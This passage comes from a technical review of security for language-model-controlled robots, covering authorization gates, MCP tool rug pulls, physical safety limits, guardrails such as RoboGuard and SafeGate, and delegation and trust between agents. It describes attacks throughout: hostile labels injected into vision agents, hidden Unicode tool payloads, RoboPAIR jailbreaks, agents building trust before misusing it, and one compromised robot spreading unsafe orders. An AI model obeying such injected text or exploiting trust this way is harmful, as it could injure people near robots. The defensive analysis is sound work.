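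A larger test of a similar gate shows the same pattern. In *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion*, Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues (2026) ran 23 kinds of attack, with 24 variants of each, against command software for a simulated 30-tonne excavator. The complete gate let through no unauthorised command in the 552 attack cases and accepted all 120 harmless ones. The researchers then removed one check at a time.

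| Check removed | Attack cases that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Origin of the data | 48 |
| Scope of the permission | 24 |
| Freshness of the approval | 72 |
| Withdrawal of permission | 48 |
| Match with the approved motion | 48 |

Every figure is a multiple of 24, which suggests that the variants of each attack succeeded or failed together. The 552 cases may therefore provide little more evidence about the gate's rules than 23 cases would. Removing checks provided better evidence, because each removal let in attacks that the remaining checks missed.

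The proofs in *AuthGuard-R* show that the gate enforces the mission the operator signed, assuming that the software checks it correctly. They don't cover a badly written policy, where the signed mission differs from what the operator wanted. They also assume that tool calls are converted accurately into the standard form. If a bug gave two different tool calls the same standard description, the gate could approve the wrong movement without anyone forging a signature.

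In a more informative test, people who did not design the gate would write missions from ordinary requests. Other testers could then look for actions that the mission permits but the operator would refuse, and for reasonable actions that the mission blocks. This test could catch mistakes like the missing battery condition before a robot moved.

### Permission that changes before the robot moves

An operator may withdraw permission after the gate has approved an action. In the excavator study, each approval produces a single-use lease that covers the exact motion, the current version of the mission and a small tolerance for joint movement. The gate checks the operator's authority again just before dispatch, then every 10 milliseconds of simulated time while the machine moves.

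For comparison, Heydari Shahna and colleagues tried a gate that ran every check at approval but, at dispatch, checked only that the approval was genuine, unexpired and unused. It let through 120 of the attack cases. In the digging simulation, the operator closed a dump site half a second after approval. This gate still let the excavator empty its full load there, while the complete gate prevented it.

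The tolerance prevents false alarms. A version that required the machine's position to match exactly also stopped every attack, but it rejected 24 harmless cases in which the tool had shifted by 4 millimetres. The complete gate could not fully undo an action already under way. When permission ended during dumping, up to 0.33 cubic metres of soil still reached the closed site, compared with 1.23 without monitoring. The simulation also paused while the software calculated how to stop, whereas a real excavator would keep moving.

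### When an approved tool changes

A carefully written policy can also fail if a tool changes after approval. Suppose an operator approves a tool that moves an arm to a named shelf. A week later, the server changes the tool's description to instruct the planner to always use the highest speed, or changes the code so that the same call moves a different arm. Security researchers call this a rug pull. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats, an attacker might replace the description after a security review, redirect the tool's traffic, or alter the code behind an unchanged interface. An attacker can also make the changes in steps too small to attract attention.

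MCP servers change often. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) studied the 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry with more than one published version. Just over half (51.1%) had changed their description, software packages or network address, and 40.6% of all 8,900 had changed a description or destination at least once while keeping the same identifiers. Moves to a different host under the same name matter more for security, and 370 servers (4.2%) had made one. Kraishan expects most of these moves to be routine, but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

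The census covers servers of every kind, not just those for robots. It also misses changes to tools, because the registry does not store tool definitions. A scan of source code from 14,353 servers found no undisguised attack instructions in tool descriptions, so such undisguised attacks appear to be rare in the public registry.

Clients do little to catch such changes. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) points out that a user's consent applies to a tool's name and not to its definition, so a server can keep the name and change everything else. Since July 2026, the Model Context Protocol has let clients subscribe to notices of changes, and each tool list has carried a time limit after which the client should fetch it again. These features keep an honest server's list up to date but don't stop a dishonest server, and the July changes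 did not add signing or pinning.

Pinning detects a change by comparing fingerprints. In the design described in InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production*, a gateway between clients and servers writes the tool names, descriptions and parameter schemas in a fixed order and calculates

h₀ = SHA-256(Canon(D₀)).

The gateway calculates a fingerprint of the approved set of definitions, D₀, as h₀ = SHA-256(Canon(D₀)), where Canon puts the definitions into a fixed format. It stores h₀ in a signed record. When the server reconnects or updates, the gateway calculates the fingerprint again and continues if it matches h₀. Otherwise, it holds the update and compares the old and new definitions.

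To reduce reviewers' work, InfoQ's version automatically approves cosmetic changes and sends only substantial ones to a person. This is risky for a robot because a new sentence in a tool's description may look cosmetic to a programmer, but the planner reads it before choosing a tool and filling in the arguments. Microsoft advises reviewing changes to tool descriptions as strictly as changes to a system prompt. The reviewer also needs to see everything the planner will read, because an attacker can hide text in Unicode characters that an approval screen does not display.

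*ToolFence* keeps two versions of the tool catalogue. The planner reads one that may include the server's own descriptions of its tools, while the controller relies on a reviewed list of tools, parameters and effects. A hostile description can still mislead the planner, but it cannot expand what the controller allows.

Signatures help clients detect imitation tools. A malicious server can copy a trusted tool's name, description and claimed publisher, so *ETDI* (2025) proposed authenticated definitions that let clients tell the copy from the original. Sharif's MCPS draft uses signed tool descriptions for the same purpose. A harmful update can also carry a valid signature, so a client that checks signatures should still pin the definitions it approved.

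Neither method detects changes in the code behind a definition. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated identical test calls to tools on 16 servers over 77 days. Seven tools changed their behaviour even though every server still reported the same version. Some changes are harmless, such as when a tool reports current conditions. In a separate test that simulated rug pulls, checking behaviour this way reduced corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%.

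Test calls are harder to use on a robot, because testing a gripper means moving it. An owner could run the tests in a simulator or an empty workspace, but a hostile server might work normally until the tests ended. For tools that control motors, it may be safer to run a reviewed copy of the server on the owner's hardware. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signed code and hash checks on packages, which would reveal a change to that copy before it ran.

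## Physical consequence: the last check before the motors

A robot arm can run reviewed software, stay within a signed mission and still hit someone. Suppose an operator authorises an arm to carry parts to a tray, and a technician leans over the tray as the arm starts to move. The permission is still valid, but the movement is now dangerous. The last check before the motors must therefore consider the arm's surroundings, and *AuthGuard-R* puts this check in a safety gate that can refuse an authorised action.

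In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that no single check can cover permission, surroundings and motion, because the necessary facts become available at different times. In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00. Software can check the plan against the caregiver's permissions before the robot senses anything. It needs current information to detect that a clinical procedure has closed Room 15 and that the corridor to Room 12 is dim enough to require a lower speed. Whether the robot keeps to that speed becomes clear only as it moves.

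Different dangers also need different kinds of software. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a collision filter cannot detect that handing someone a knife is dangerous. A language model might recognise the danger, but it is too slow to prevent a collision. The paper proposes one gate for plans and another for motor commands. Both papers argue for a design without testing it.

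### Physical Impact Tiers

Ranathunga and colleagues calculate the Physical Impact Tier of a tool call as follows:

tier = max(tier of the tool, tier of the parameters, tier of the surroundings).

Suppose a tool that moves an arm has a base tier of 1, because a slow movement in an empty workspace is easy to reverse. The planner requests a speed that counts as tier 2, and a sensor detects a person nearby, which counts as tier 3. The request's tier is max(1, 2, 3) = 3, so the system suspends the movement and asks a human principal to approve it. If the person walks away, the request drops to tier 2.

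| Tier | Possible harm | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, because the call has only digital effects | Permit and log |
| 1 | Fully reversible effects within normal limits | Permit and log |
| 2 | Effects that take effort to reverse, with a minor risk if the call is wrong | Permit if the agent's trust score is high enough; otherwise ask a person |
| 3 | Equipment damage or minor injury | Ask a person; refuse if nobody answers in time |
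| 4 | Serious injury or damage to infrastructure | Refuse, unless two people have authorised it in advance |

Because the formula takes the maximum, a low speed does not offset the presence of a person, and an empty room does not lower a tool's base tier. But several moderate risks also never combine to raise the tier. A fairly fast arm carrying a fairly heavy part past fairly fragile equipment would stay at tier 2, even if the combination called for more caution.

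Ranathunga and colleagues do not explain how to convert a speed, weight or distance into a tier, which would be most of the engineering work. The tier of the surroundings comes from sensors or from the Vision agent, so an attacker who hides a person from the camera lowers the tier. The response at tier 2 is also vulnerable because it depends on a trust score built partly from past behaviour, and a planner that read a hostile sign a moment ago may still have a good score. Human approval takes time, so the software would need to recalculate the tier after the approver answers.

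### Sixty runs with two models

If planners reliably slowed down near people, a separate check would matter less. Ranathunga and colleagues tested whether they do, using Cobot-Claw and its UR3e arm. They asked it to sweep the arm from left to right in small joint movements and did not mention speed. One version of the prompt contained only this task, a second added that a fragile glass object was on the table below the arm's path, and a third added that a human operator was standing 0.5 m from the base. Gemma 4, running locally, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in the cloud, each received every version ten times, for 60 runs in total.

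| Situation stated in the prompt | Assigned tier | Mean speed, Gemma 4 | Mean speed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hazard mentioned | 1 | 0.500 rad/s | 0.42 rad/s |
| Glass below the path | 2 | 0.500 rad/s | 0.17 rad/s |
| Person 0.5 m from the base | 3 | 0.500 rad/s | 0.21 rad/s |

Gemma did not adjust its speed for either hazard. Claude at least halved its speed for both, but moved slightly faster near the person than near the glass. That difference of 0.04 rad/s is smaller than the standard deviation among the runs with a person (0.047), so it is weak evidence that Claude consistently slows down more near glass. A more worrying result is that Claude's speed varied from 0.15 to 0.30 rad/s with the same person in the same place. Ranathunga and colleagues infer that an attacker could repeat a command until the model produced a dangerous value.

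None of these speeds was extreme. A UR3e reaches about half a metre, so turning its base at 0.5 rad/s moves the tip of the fully extended arm at about 0.25 m/s. But the figures are averages over all the movements in a run, which can hide a brief faster one.

The models learned about the glass and the person from a sentence in the prompt, not from a camera. A working robot would also have to notice the hazard, so the test may make the planners look more careful than they would be in practice. The test also included no attacks.

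### Limits on speed, force and separation

Industrial robots already have limits of this kind. The main standard is ISO 10218, whose second part covers complete robot installations. ISO (2025) lists the February 2025 edition as current. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares that edition with the 2011 one and finds that the newer edition absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066, a separate specification for robots that share a workspace with people.

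Where a reduced speed is required, the standard caps it at 250 mm/s. For robots that may touch people, it gives force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body. It distinguishes between clamping, where the person cannot pull away, and an impact from which the body part can recoil. The table of body limits is informative, meaning guidance, but the main text requires installers to measure contact forces and pressures. The standard also defines a class of small robots, with a moving mass up to 10 kg, force up to 50 N and speed up to 250 mm/s, and allows them less demanding safety electronics.

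Another method avoids contact by slowing the robot as a person approaches. The rules for calculating the separation distance are now a binding part of the standard. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the usual formula for the highest permitted speed towards a person:

v_max = √(v_h² + (aT)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT − v_h.

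Here d is the current distance, C the minimum acceptable distance, v_h the person's walking speed, a the robot's braking rate and T its reaction time. With their values (C = 0.25 m, v_h = 1.6 m/s, a = 2.5 m/s² and T = 0.15 s), a robot 1 m from a person may approach at 0.56 m/s. At 0.6 m the limit falls to 0.13 m/s, and at 0.49 m the robot must be stationary. Under this rule, the arm in the Cobot-Claw test would have had to stop almost completely whenever it came within half a metre of the person. An installer who relied on force limits instead could let the arm keep moving slowly.

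This caution makes robots much less productive. Parma and colleagues simulated 15,000 seconds of work with a person moving nearby, and an arm that followed the usual formula completed 41 laps of its task. An arm whose controller predicted the person's movement completed 789, although it reached only 93% of its planned points. When the predictive controller was tested on a physical arm, the arm sometimes kept moving towards the person briefly after the gap had become too small, because it could not reverse instantly.

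Such limits do not depend on the planner's input, but Sun and Zhang's test with a false email showed that they still need protection from tampering. The 2025 edition requires safety settings to be protected against unauthorised change, including with checksums that can reveal an altered value. It also requires an assessment of cyber threats, which the 2011 edition did not cover.

The standard does not cover every robot with a language-model planner, because it excludes healthcare, household use, service robots that the public can approach, and the movement of robots mounted on mobile platforms. A hospital delivery robot therefore needs limits from another source. Limits on speed and force also don't account for the meaning of an action, so a robot can comply with them and still block an emergency exit by standing still.

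### RoboGuard: rules that fit the scene

RoboGuard addresses dangers like the blocked exit by interpreting general rules for the robot's current surroundings. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) gave it three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone and stay away from hazardous areas. A second language model, separate from the planner, receives these rules and a map of the objects and regions around the robot. It doesn't receive the user's prompt, so a hostile prompt cannot reach it directly.

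This second model writes constraints in linear temporal logic, a notation for what must hold throughout a sequence of actions. For a map with a person and a doorway, it might write

G ¬goto(person) and G(goto(doorway) → F ¬goto(doorway)).

G means "always", F means "eventually" and ¬ means "not", so the robot must never go to the person, and if it goes to the doorway it must eventually leave. An ordinary program then translates the planner's proposal into the same notation and checks it step by step. If the proposal satisfies the constraints, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, RoboGuard replaces it with a plan that satisfies them.

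The doorway rule, an example from the paper, shows how a constraint can require less than intended. The model wrote that the robot must leave immediately, but the rule uses "eventually", which sets no deadline. A robot could block the exit for ten minutes and still comply.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard against RoboPAIR, in which one language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until the robot's planner accepts it. In 210 simulated trials, RoboGuard reduced unsafe execution from 92.3% to 2.3%. The rate was 5.2% when the attacker could see the guard's internal state. On a physical Jackal, a small wheeled robot, all 35 harmful requests succeeded without the guard and none succeeded with it. RoboGuard blocked none of the safe tasks. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review, reports that the later published version puts the unsafe execution rate with RoboGuard below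 3%.

Most of this protection depends on the second model's reasoning. In one set of simulations, the attack succeeded in 4.3% of trials when the model explained each constraint before writing it, and in 12.8% when it wrote the formulas directly. RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. In one test, the researchers told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map was empty at first, so the constraint against this appeared only after the robot had detected someone. An attacker who kept the person off the map would have prevented the constraint from being written.

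Independent results are much less favourable. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked a simulated household robot. RoboGuard did not intervene in 82% of unsafe episodes, although completed hazards fell from 47.7% to 23.9%. That drop of about 24 percentage points is larger than the 18% of episodes in which RoboGuard intervened, so something else must have contributed. The household tasks involved dangers such as fire, electric shock and poisoning, whereas RoboGuard's original tests mostly concerned where a mobile robot went and what it inspected.

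### SafeGate's task contracts

SafeGate starts earlier, with the command, and writes a separate safety contract for each task. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, designed it around ideas from ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots. A language model lists possible hazards in the command, the surroundings and the system's information about the person. The software matches each hazard to a human-written template, and fixed rules then authorise, defer or reject the command. If a robot is told to bring someone hot coffee and the system has no information on whether that person is a small child, SafeGate should ask.

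An authorised task receives a contract with three kinds of condition:

- An invariant must hold in every state, such as "the cup stays upright".
- A guard must hold before a particular action, such as "the person is ready" before the robot lets go of the cup.
- An abort condition must never occur, such as "liquid on the floor".

Before the robot starts, SafeGate simulates the plan and checks it against the contract at every step. During the task, it checks again before and after each action. Any violation halts the robot, and the monitor then rejects every further action, so the planner cannot override the halt.

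Obi and colleagues compared the first part of SafeGate, which decides whether to accept a command, with other systems on their own set of 230 commands. One of these systems, SELP, derives its safety constraints from the wording of the command.

| System | Unsafe commands accepted, out of 100 | Safe commands accepted, out of 83 | Ambiguous commands deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0 | 77 | 28.3% |
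| GPT-4o with a safety prompt | 0 | 43 | 91.3% |
| SELP | 26 | 71 | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 39 | 62 | Cannot defer |

SafeGate had the best balance between safety and usefulness, but it asked for clarification on fewer than a third of the ambiguous commands, for which asking was the correct response. The same team wrote the benchmark, the first templates and the system, which may have favoured SafeGate. Zero failures in 100 commands is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The tests on a physical robot produced only a qualitative report that the contracts and monitoring were useful.

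The benchmark tested SafeGate with unsafe and defective commands, but not with attacks on SafeGate itself. Unlike RoboGuard's second model, SafeGate's hazard-finding model reads the user's command, so a command written to hide a hazard could lead to an incomplete list of hazards. The fixed rules can act only on what the list contains.

A care robot would need both task contracts and the limits in ISO 10218, which work on different timescales. A contract can require a cup to be upright or a recipient to be ready, but SafeGate checks it only between actions. Parma and colleagues' controller recalculated the distance to the person 500 times a second. If someone steps in front of a robot halfway through a long movement, SafeGate may not check again until the movement ends, whereas a separation limit would slow the robot at once.

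### When permitted moves add up

Simple numbers show how permitted commands can combine into a collision. Suppose an arm is 1 m from a person and a rule allows any movement of up to 0.2 m. The planner requests five movements of 0.2 m towards the person. Each obeys the rule, but

1 m − 5 × 0.2 m = 0,

so the last one reaches the person. The table adds the speed that the separation formula would allow at the start of each move.

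| Move | Gap before | Gap after | Allowed by the 0.2 m rule? | Highest permitted speed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 m | 0.8 m | Yes | 0.56 m/s |
| 2 | 0.8 m | 0.6 m | Yes | 0.36 m/s |
| 3 | 0.6 m | 0.4 m | Yes | 0.13 m/s |
| 4 | 0.4 m | 0.2 m | Yes | 0 |
| 5 | 0.2 m | 0 | Yes | 0 |

A live separation limit would stop the arm during the third move, when its distance from the person reached 0.49 m. This would protect the person but leave the arm partway through its job, perhaps holding something heavy. Checking the whole sequence first would prevent the arm from starting.

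To do this, software starts from the current state s₀ and predicts the state after each action:

sᵢ = f(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ).

The last check predicts the state after each action and rejects the plan if any predicted state is unsafe. In the example, the predicted gap after move i is 1 − 0.2i metres. The gap would be 0.4 m after the third move, below the 0.49 m minimum, so the check rejects the plan before the motors turn. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) describes a verifier that applies each action to a temporary copy of the world state and looks for unsafe conditions after every step. SafeGate's simulation works similarly.

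Checking the state after each action can still miss hazards during the action. A robot arm may start safely on a person's left and finish safely on their right, but swing through the space where they are standing. *EvoPlan* (2026) expands each movement into a series of waypoints. It checks these against a constraint on position and time before the robot moves, then monitors them during the movement. Its developers have run it on a Jackal robot. EvoPlan learns the constraint from demonstrations, so the constraint may not cover hazards that never arose in them.

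A sequence of actions can also be safe at every step but leave a hazard behind, such as a box at the top of a staircase. In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026), a verification agent checks the goal for harmful results before planning begins. A separate judge then assesses the plan without seeing the planner's explanation of why it is safe. This helps guard against a manipulated planner, which might write a persuasive explanation for an unsafe plan.

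All these checks predict what will happen from a description of the current state. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey, warns that a plan can pass verification while relying on outdated sensor data or missing assumptions about contact. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers the 1 m gap in about 0.6 seconds, so a plan approved two seconds ago may be unsafe. The robot therefore needs a fresh measurement before each hazardous action and a live limit during it.

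Fresh measurements matter most for actions that the robot cannot undo. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) describes a planner that lets a robot on the Moon attempt an irreversible action only if sensors confirm the action's preconditions just beforehand. The paper proves that false beliefs or reports from the planner cannot trigger such an action when its preconditions are unmet. The proof assumes that the sensors are correct and that nothing changes between the measurement and the start of the action. The second assumption is harder to satisfy in a busy factory than on the Moon.

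Some planners never produce a complete sequence to check. ROSClaw's, for example, can choose one velocity command at a time. An attacker could also split the five movements between two plans, each acceptable on its own. The check should start from the robot's measured position each time and use the remaining distance to the person as well as the length of the next move. Detecting patterns that develop over many tasks requires the longer record that the behaviour layer keeps.

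## Trust between agents

When several agents work together, the agent that moves the robot may be acting on a message from another agent that has read hostile content. The last check before the motors can catch a dangerous movement, but it cannot verify that the agents who passed along the request were authorized to make it. The trust layer covers these messages between agents.

### From a weak agent to a strong one

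Suppose an orchestrator, a vision agent, a configuration agent and a motion agent run a robot arm, much as in Cobot-Claw. The vision agent can only read the camera. An attacker puts a label on a part saying that the workspace is clear and the arm should use full speed. The vision agent copies this into its report, the orchestrator includes it in its instructions, and the motion agent moves the arm. The attacker never contacted the motion agent, which received messages only from agents with valid credentials.

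Ranathunga and colleagues call this delegation-chain amplification. Their rule for the possible harm from a hostile input at agent i can be written as

H(i) = max h(j), taken over agent i and every agent j that its messages can reach,

where h(j) is the worst harm that agent j can do with its own tools. The vision agent might rate 0 by itself and 3 as part of the team. An owner who assessed the agents one at a time would therefore underestimate it, and might give it the weakest protection. The value of H(i) can also rise without any change to agent i, for instance when someone connects a stronger arm to the same orchestrator.

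### Authority that can only shrink

Under the trust layer's rules, authority can only shrink along the chain, and trust in one agent does not extend to the next. Ranathunga and colleagues also require software to check the receiving agent again at every boundary. The chain must begin with a human principal, so a label or a retrieved document cannot start a request by itself. A nightly patrol started by a timer would need to be linked to the person who scheduled it.

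Without such rules, permissions tend to grow as agents pass them on. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls it "authority drift" when a permission becomes broader, harder to trace or longer-lasting before it reaches a tool.

The shrinking rule has a simple mathematical form. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, consider a chain v₀ → v₁ → … → vₖ that starts with the principal. If C₁ is the set of operations that the first handover permits, C₂ the set that the second permits, and so on, the last agent's authority D satisfies

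D ⊆ C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₖ.

An operation has to appear in every set to survive. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, adds prohibited combinations, such as reading a confidential file and then sending an external message. When two scopes meet, the result is

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂),

where R stands for resources, A for types of action, D for classes of data and X for prohibited combinations. Permissions intersect while prohibitions accumulate, so an agent further down cannot drop a restriction that an earlier one imposed. Software outside the language model does the calculation.

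Suppose an operator asks the four agents to put a part in a tray. The operator's grant covers reading the camera, reading the arm's settings, gripping, and moving between the bench and the tray at up to 0.25 m/s. The vision agent's role allows it only to read the camera. The configuration agent may read and change settings, and the motion agent may grip and move anywhere at up to 1 m/s.

| Route of the request | Authority that remains |
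|---|---|
| Operator → orchestrator → vision | Read the camera |
| Operator → orchestrator → configuration | Read settings |
| Operator → orchestrator → motion | Grip; move between bench and tray at up to 0.25 m/s |
| Operator → orchestrator → vision → motion | None |
| Operator → orchestrator → vision → configuration | None |

If the hostile label leads the vision agent to order a fast movement directly, the motion agent has no authority to carry it out, because the vision agent's permission to use the camera does not overlap with the motion agent's permission to move the arm. If the label misleads the orchestrator instead, the arm still cannot exceed 0.25 m/s or leave the area between bench and tray. The orchestrator also cannot have the speed limit changed, because the operator never granted permission to change settings.

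The calculation depends on which route the software assigns to a request. Khan and Syed require each request to rely on one authenticated route, taken from trusted records, and they forbid an agent to combine permissions from several routes. This rule is harder to apply inside the motion agent, whose language model may read messages from the orchestrator and the vision agent together. The model could act on a hostile message from the vision agent while carrying out a valid task from the orchestrator. The task's limits would still hold, but the hostile message could influence any choice within them.

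False information is a bigger gap. If the label falsely states that the tray has moved to the other end of the bench, the vision agent can report this without needing any authority. The orchestrator passes on the new position, which lies inside the permitted area, and the arm drops the part on the floor.

Some permissions have no obvious order from broad to narrow. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a framework for agent permissions, notes that narrowing requires an ordering of scopes, which depends on the domain. A lower speed limit is usually the narrower one. But a lower limit on gripping force could make an arm drop what it is carrying, so software that always chose the lower number could create a hazard.

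The rule also makes the orchestrator a valuable target, because it must hold every permission that it passes on. A first grant that is too broad would remain so at every later delegation. According to the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), some systems let a model help choose the scope for a task. Cryptography can then stop later agents from widening that scope, but it cannot correct the model's choice.

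### Where ordinary authentication stops

Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) illustrates the problem with a client, an agent platform and a downstream tool or agent. The client logs in to the platform, and the platform logs in separately to the tool. The client's request depends on both logins, but the client and the tool have not established trust directly, so the client trusts the tool only because it trusts the platform.

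A command to a robot might pass from an operator's tablet to the computer running the agents, and then to the MCP server that controls the arm. The server can identify the agent platform as the caller, but not who wanted the arm to move. Red Hat finds that agents often log in with a fixed identifier and secret, that their tokens don't identify a user, and that some tools accept a shared key with broad access.

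Its remedy is OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an existing internet standard:

1. The tablet gives the platform Token A, which names the operator.
2. Before calling the arm's server, the platform sends Token A to an identity provider. It asks for a new token that works only at that server, with fewer permissions and a shorter life.
3. The provider checks Token A and issues Token B. The subject field still names the operator, and a separate actor field names the platform.
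4. The server checks Token B and can record that the platform requested the movement on the operator's behalf.

Keeping both names helps investigators trace a request. If the platform only forwarded Token A, the server's records would omit the platform, and if it used its own key, they would omit the operator.

Muruaga points out that the standard can record a chain of actors but does not calculate a narrower scope at each step. If the platform requests the full scope of Token A and the provider's policy allows it, Token B will be just as broad. The operator's name can also give false reassurance. Because the operator started the task, the name would appear in Token B even if the request for full speed came from a label.

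Red Hat also proposes workload attestation, in which a downstream agent must prove that it is running in a trusted state before it handles a request. This could detect altered software but would not detect a planner that has read a hostile sign, since the planner's software is unchanged. The proposal comes from a blog about technology still in development and includes no attack tests.

### When an agent fails during a task

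Tokens can remain valid after the agent that delegated the work has become unsafe. Khan and Syed therefore separate the authority an agent received, D, from what it may use at a given moment, E. In simplified notation, their rule is

E(t) = D ∩ B(t) ∩ K(t).

B contains the operations that branch of the work allows in its current state, which may be normal, restricted or "jail". K contains those the policy allows given the latest reports about the requesting agent and the agents above it. In their example, an agent may read and write until a monitor reports a problem two steps up the chain. It can then still read but not write, although its own credentials have not changed. Similarly, a motion agent might lose permission to move the arm but keep permission to report its position.

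If the vision agent reads hostile text, its reports can affect the orchestrator too, so the software can mark the orchestrator's work on that task as tainted and recheck anything that depends on it. The orchestrator's unrelated tasks continue. The survey describes a similar idea in VERA, which can revoke one delegation in a network while a shared agent keeps working for anyone who still has another valid route to it.

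*Agent-ZTA* relies on another system to detect the compromise. By default, it refuses a request when a required report is missing or out of date, so an attacker who blocked the reports could stop the work. Khan and Syed also do not assume that software can interrupt an action already in progress, which leaves the safety controls to stop an arm that is already moving. Their paper gives definitions and worked cases but no measurements.

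### Tests on software agents

Muruaga implemented the shrinking rule and ran 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight handovers. The software decided every request correctly, accepting 23 and refusing 76. These tests compare the code with its own specification, so they are weak evidence about how a team of language models would behave.

Other tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly, as if the model were fully compromised. Attempts to send data out, which had succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases, all failed. Across all types of attack, 18 of 609 succeeded, and in 14 of those the harmful action was of the same type as the legitimate one. A robot would face this problem constantly, because moving to the wrong table is the same type of action as moving to the right one. The protection also reduced the share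 of tasks the agents completed by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve blocked actions.

Muruaga's design also sets cumulative budgets, for example for irreversible actions, and each agent inherits the usage of earlier agents. A planner therefore cannot reset a budget by creating a new helper, but it can do so by starting a new session, since the restrictions on combinations do not carry over.

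*A Formal Security Framework for Model Context Protocol-Based Tool Access* (Alam, 2026), listed by the University of Turku, tests a broader framework in simulation. The framework covers users, orchestrators, sub-agents and MCP servers, and combines narrowly scoped tokens, signed tool descriptions, cleaning of the text that agents read, and authentication of messages between agents. Alam simulated five threats, including hijacked orchestrators and prompt injection from one agent to another, on the benchmarks AgentBench, ToolBench and APIBench. The framework reduced successful attacks by 91.3% and increased mean latency by 4.7%.

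Those benchmarks test software agents, not robots. The 91.3% reduction is relative, so if 80 of 100 attacks had succeeded without the framework, about seven would still succeed with it. On a robot, those attacks could cause collisions, which would matter more than bad database queries. The combined figure doesn't show how much the delegation rules contributed. The delay looks manageable for planning. If the same percentage applied to ROSClaw's planner turns of one to three seconds, it would add roughly 0.05 to 0.14 seconds.

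### Trust scores

A fixed scope does not adjust to an agent's behavior, so some designs add a score that rises and falls with it. Ranathunga and colleagues propose basing the score on past interactions, signs of unusual activity and the passage of time. They do not give a formula, but work on software agents shows what one might look like.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaTrust*, calculate an agent's score as

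T = α / (α + β),

where α grows with each safe instruction and β with each unsafe one. Unsafe instructions count for much more, so trust falls faster than it rises. A small language model screens each instruction, and doubtful ones go to a jury of other agents whose votes carry more weight if they have high scores themselves. When a score drops below 0.3, the software isolates the agent and starts a clean copy in its place.

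Scores also need a way to discount old evidence. *SGTO-MAS* (2026) does this by averaging:

T(t+1) = λT(t) + (1 − λ)(S(t) − R(t)),

where S measures compliance in the latest round and R is a penalty for risk. With λ = 0.9, evidence from ten rounds ago has about 35% of its original weight. This lets an agent recover from an honest mistake, but an attacker could also recover by behaving well for a while. A separate correction stops a new agent from earning high confidence after only a few interactions.

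The main danger is that an attacker can earn trust in order to misuse it. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) calls this trust camouflage. The paper's defence checks each message as well as the agent's record, which limits the damage if the message check detects the attack.

The trust formula determines how much misuse an agent with a good record can commit before it is blocked. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), a shared memory for agents, starts each agent at 1.0 and blocks it from writing or deleting below 0.3. Each flagged item lowers the score by 0.03 divided by 1 + 0.01n, where n is the number of earlier signals about that agent. A new agent would be blocked after 27 flagged items in a row. After 400 earlier signals, an agent with a score of 1.0 could produce more than 130 before being blocked. DynaTrust's fraction has a similar weakness, because a large α reduces the effect of each new penalty.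 The average in *SGTO-MAS* limits the benefit of a long record, since old rounds keep losing weight.

Li and colleagues designed DynaTrust to defend against agents that behave well until a trigger appears. On coding tasks, it stopped 92.4% of attacks on average and wrongly flagged 2.2% of harmless tasks. A stricter version that isolated an agent after one failed check stopped 94.8% of attacks but wrongly flagged 15.3% of harmless tasks. The agents completed 85.4% of harmless tasks without any defence, 84.9% with DynaTrust and 66.5% with the stricter version.

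That tolerance may be too generous for a robot, because an injury cannot be undone, unlike bad code, which a programmer can usually discard. In a test of 100 turns with 20 attacks, the hostile agent's score fell sharply at turns 7 and 34, but the software did not isolate it until turn 69. The instruction checks could still block individual attacks in the meantime.

It would be safer to let a trust score remove permissions but never add any. In Khan and Syed's formula, an agent can regain lost authority, but its current authority (E) can never exceed its original grant (D). Tier 2 of the Physical Impact Tiers breaks this rule because a high trust score there replaces a person's approval.

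### One compromised robot in a fleet

The same problem arises when each agent controls its own robot. Dorzhiev cites an experiment from *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (2026), by Huang, Liu and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology. This group is separate from the one behind the Huang survey discussed earlier. They simulated teams of robots patrolling a warehouse, working in a hospital or escorting hazardous cargo. Each robot had its own language model and exchanged messages with the others in ordinary language.

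The attacker could talk to only one robot. The attacker first persuaded that robot to accept a made-up coordination protocol and pass it on until the others had confirmed it, then used the protocol to request unsafe actions, such as leaving a patrol zone or switching on a camera in a private area.

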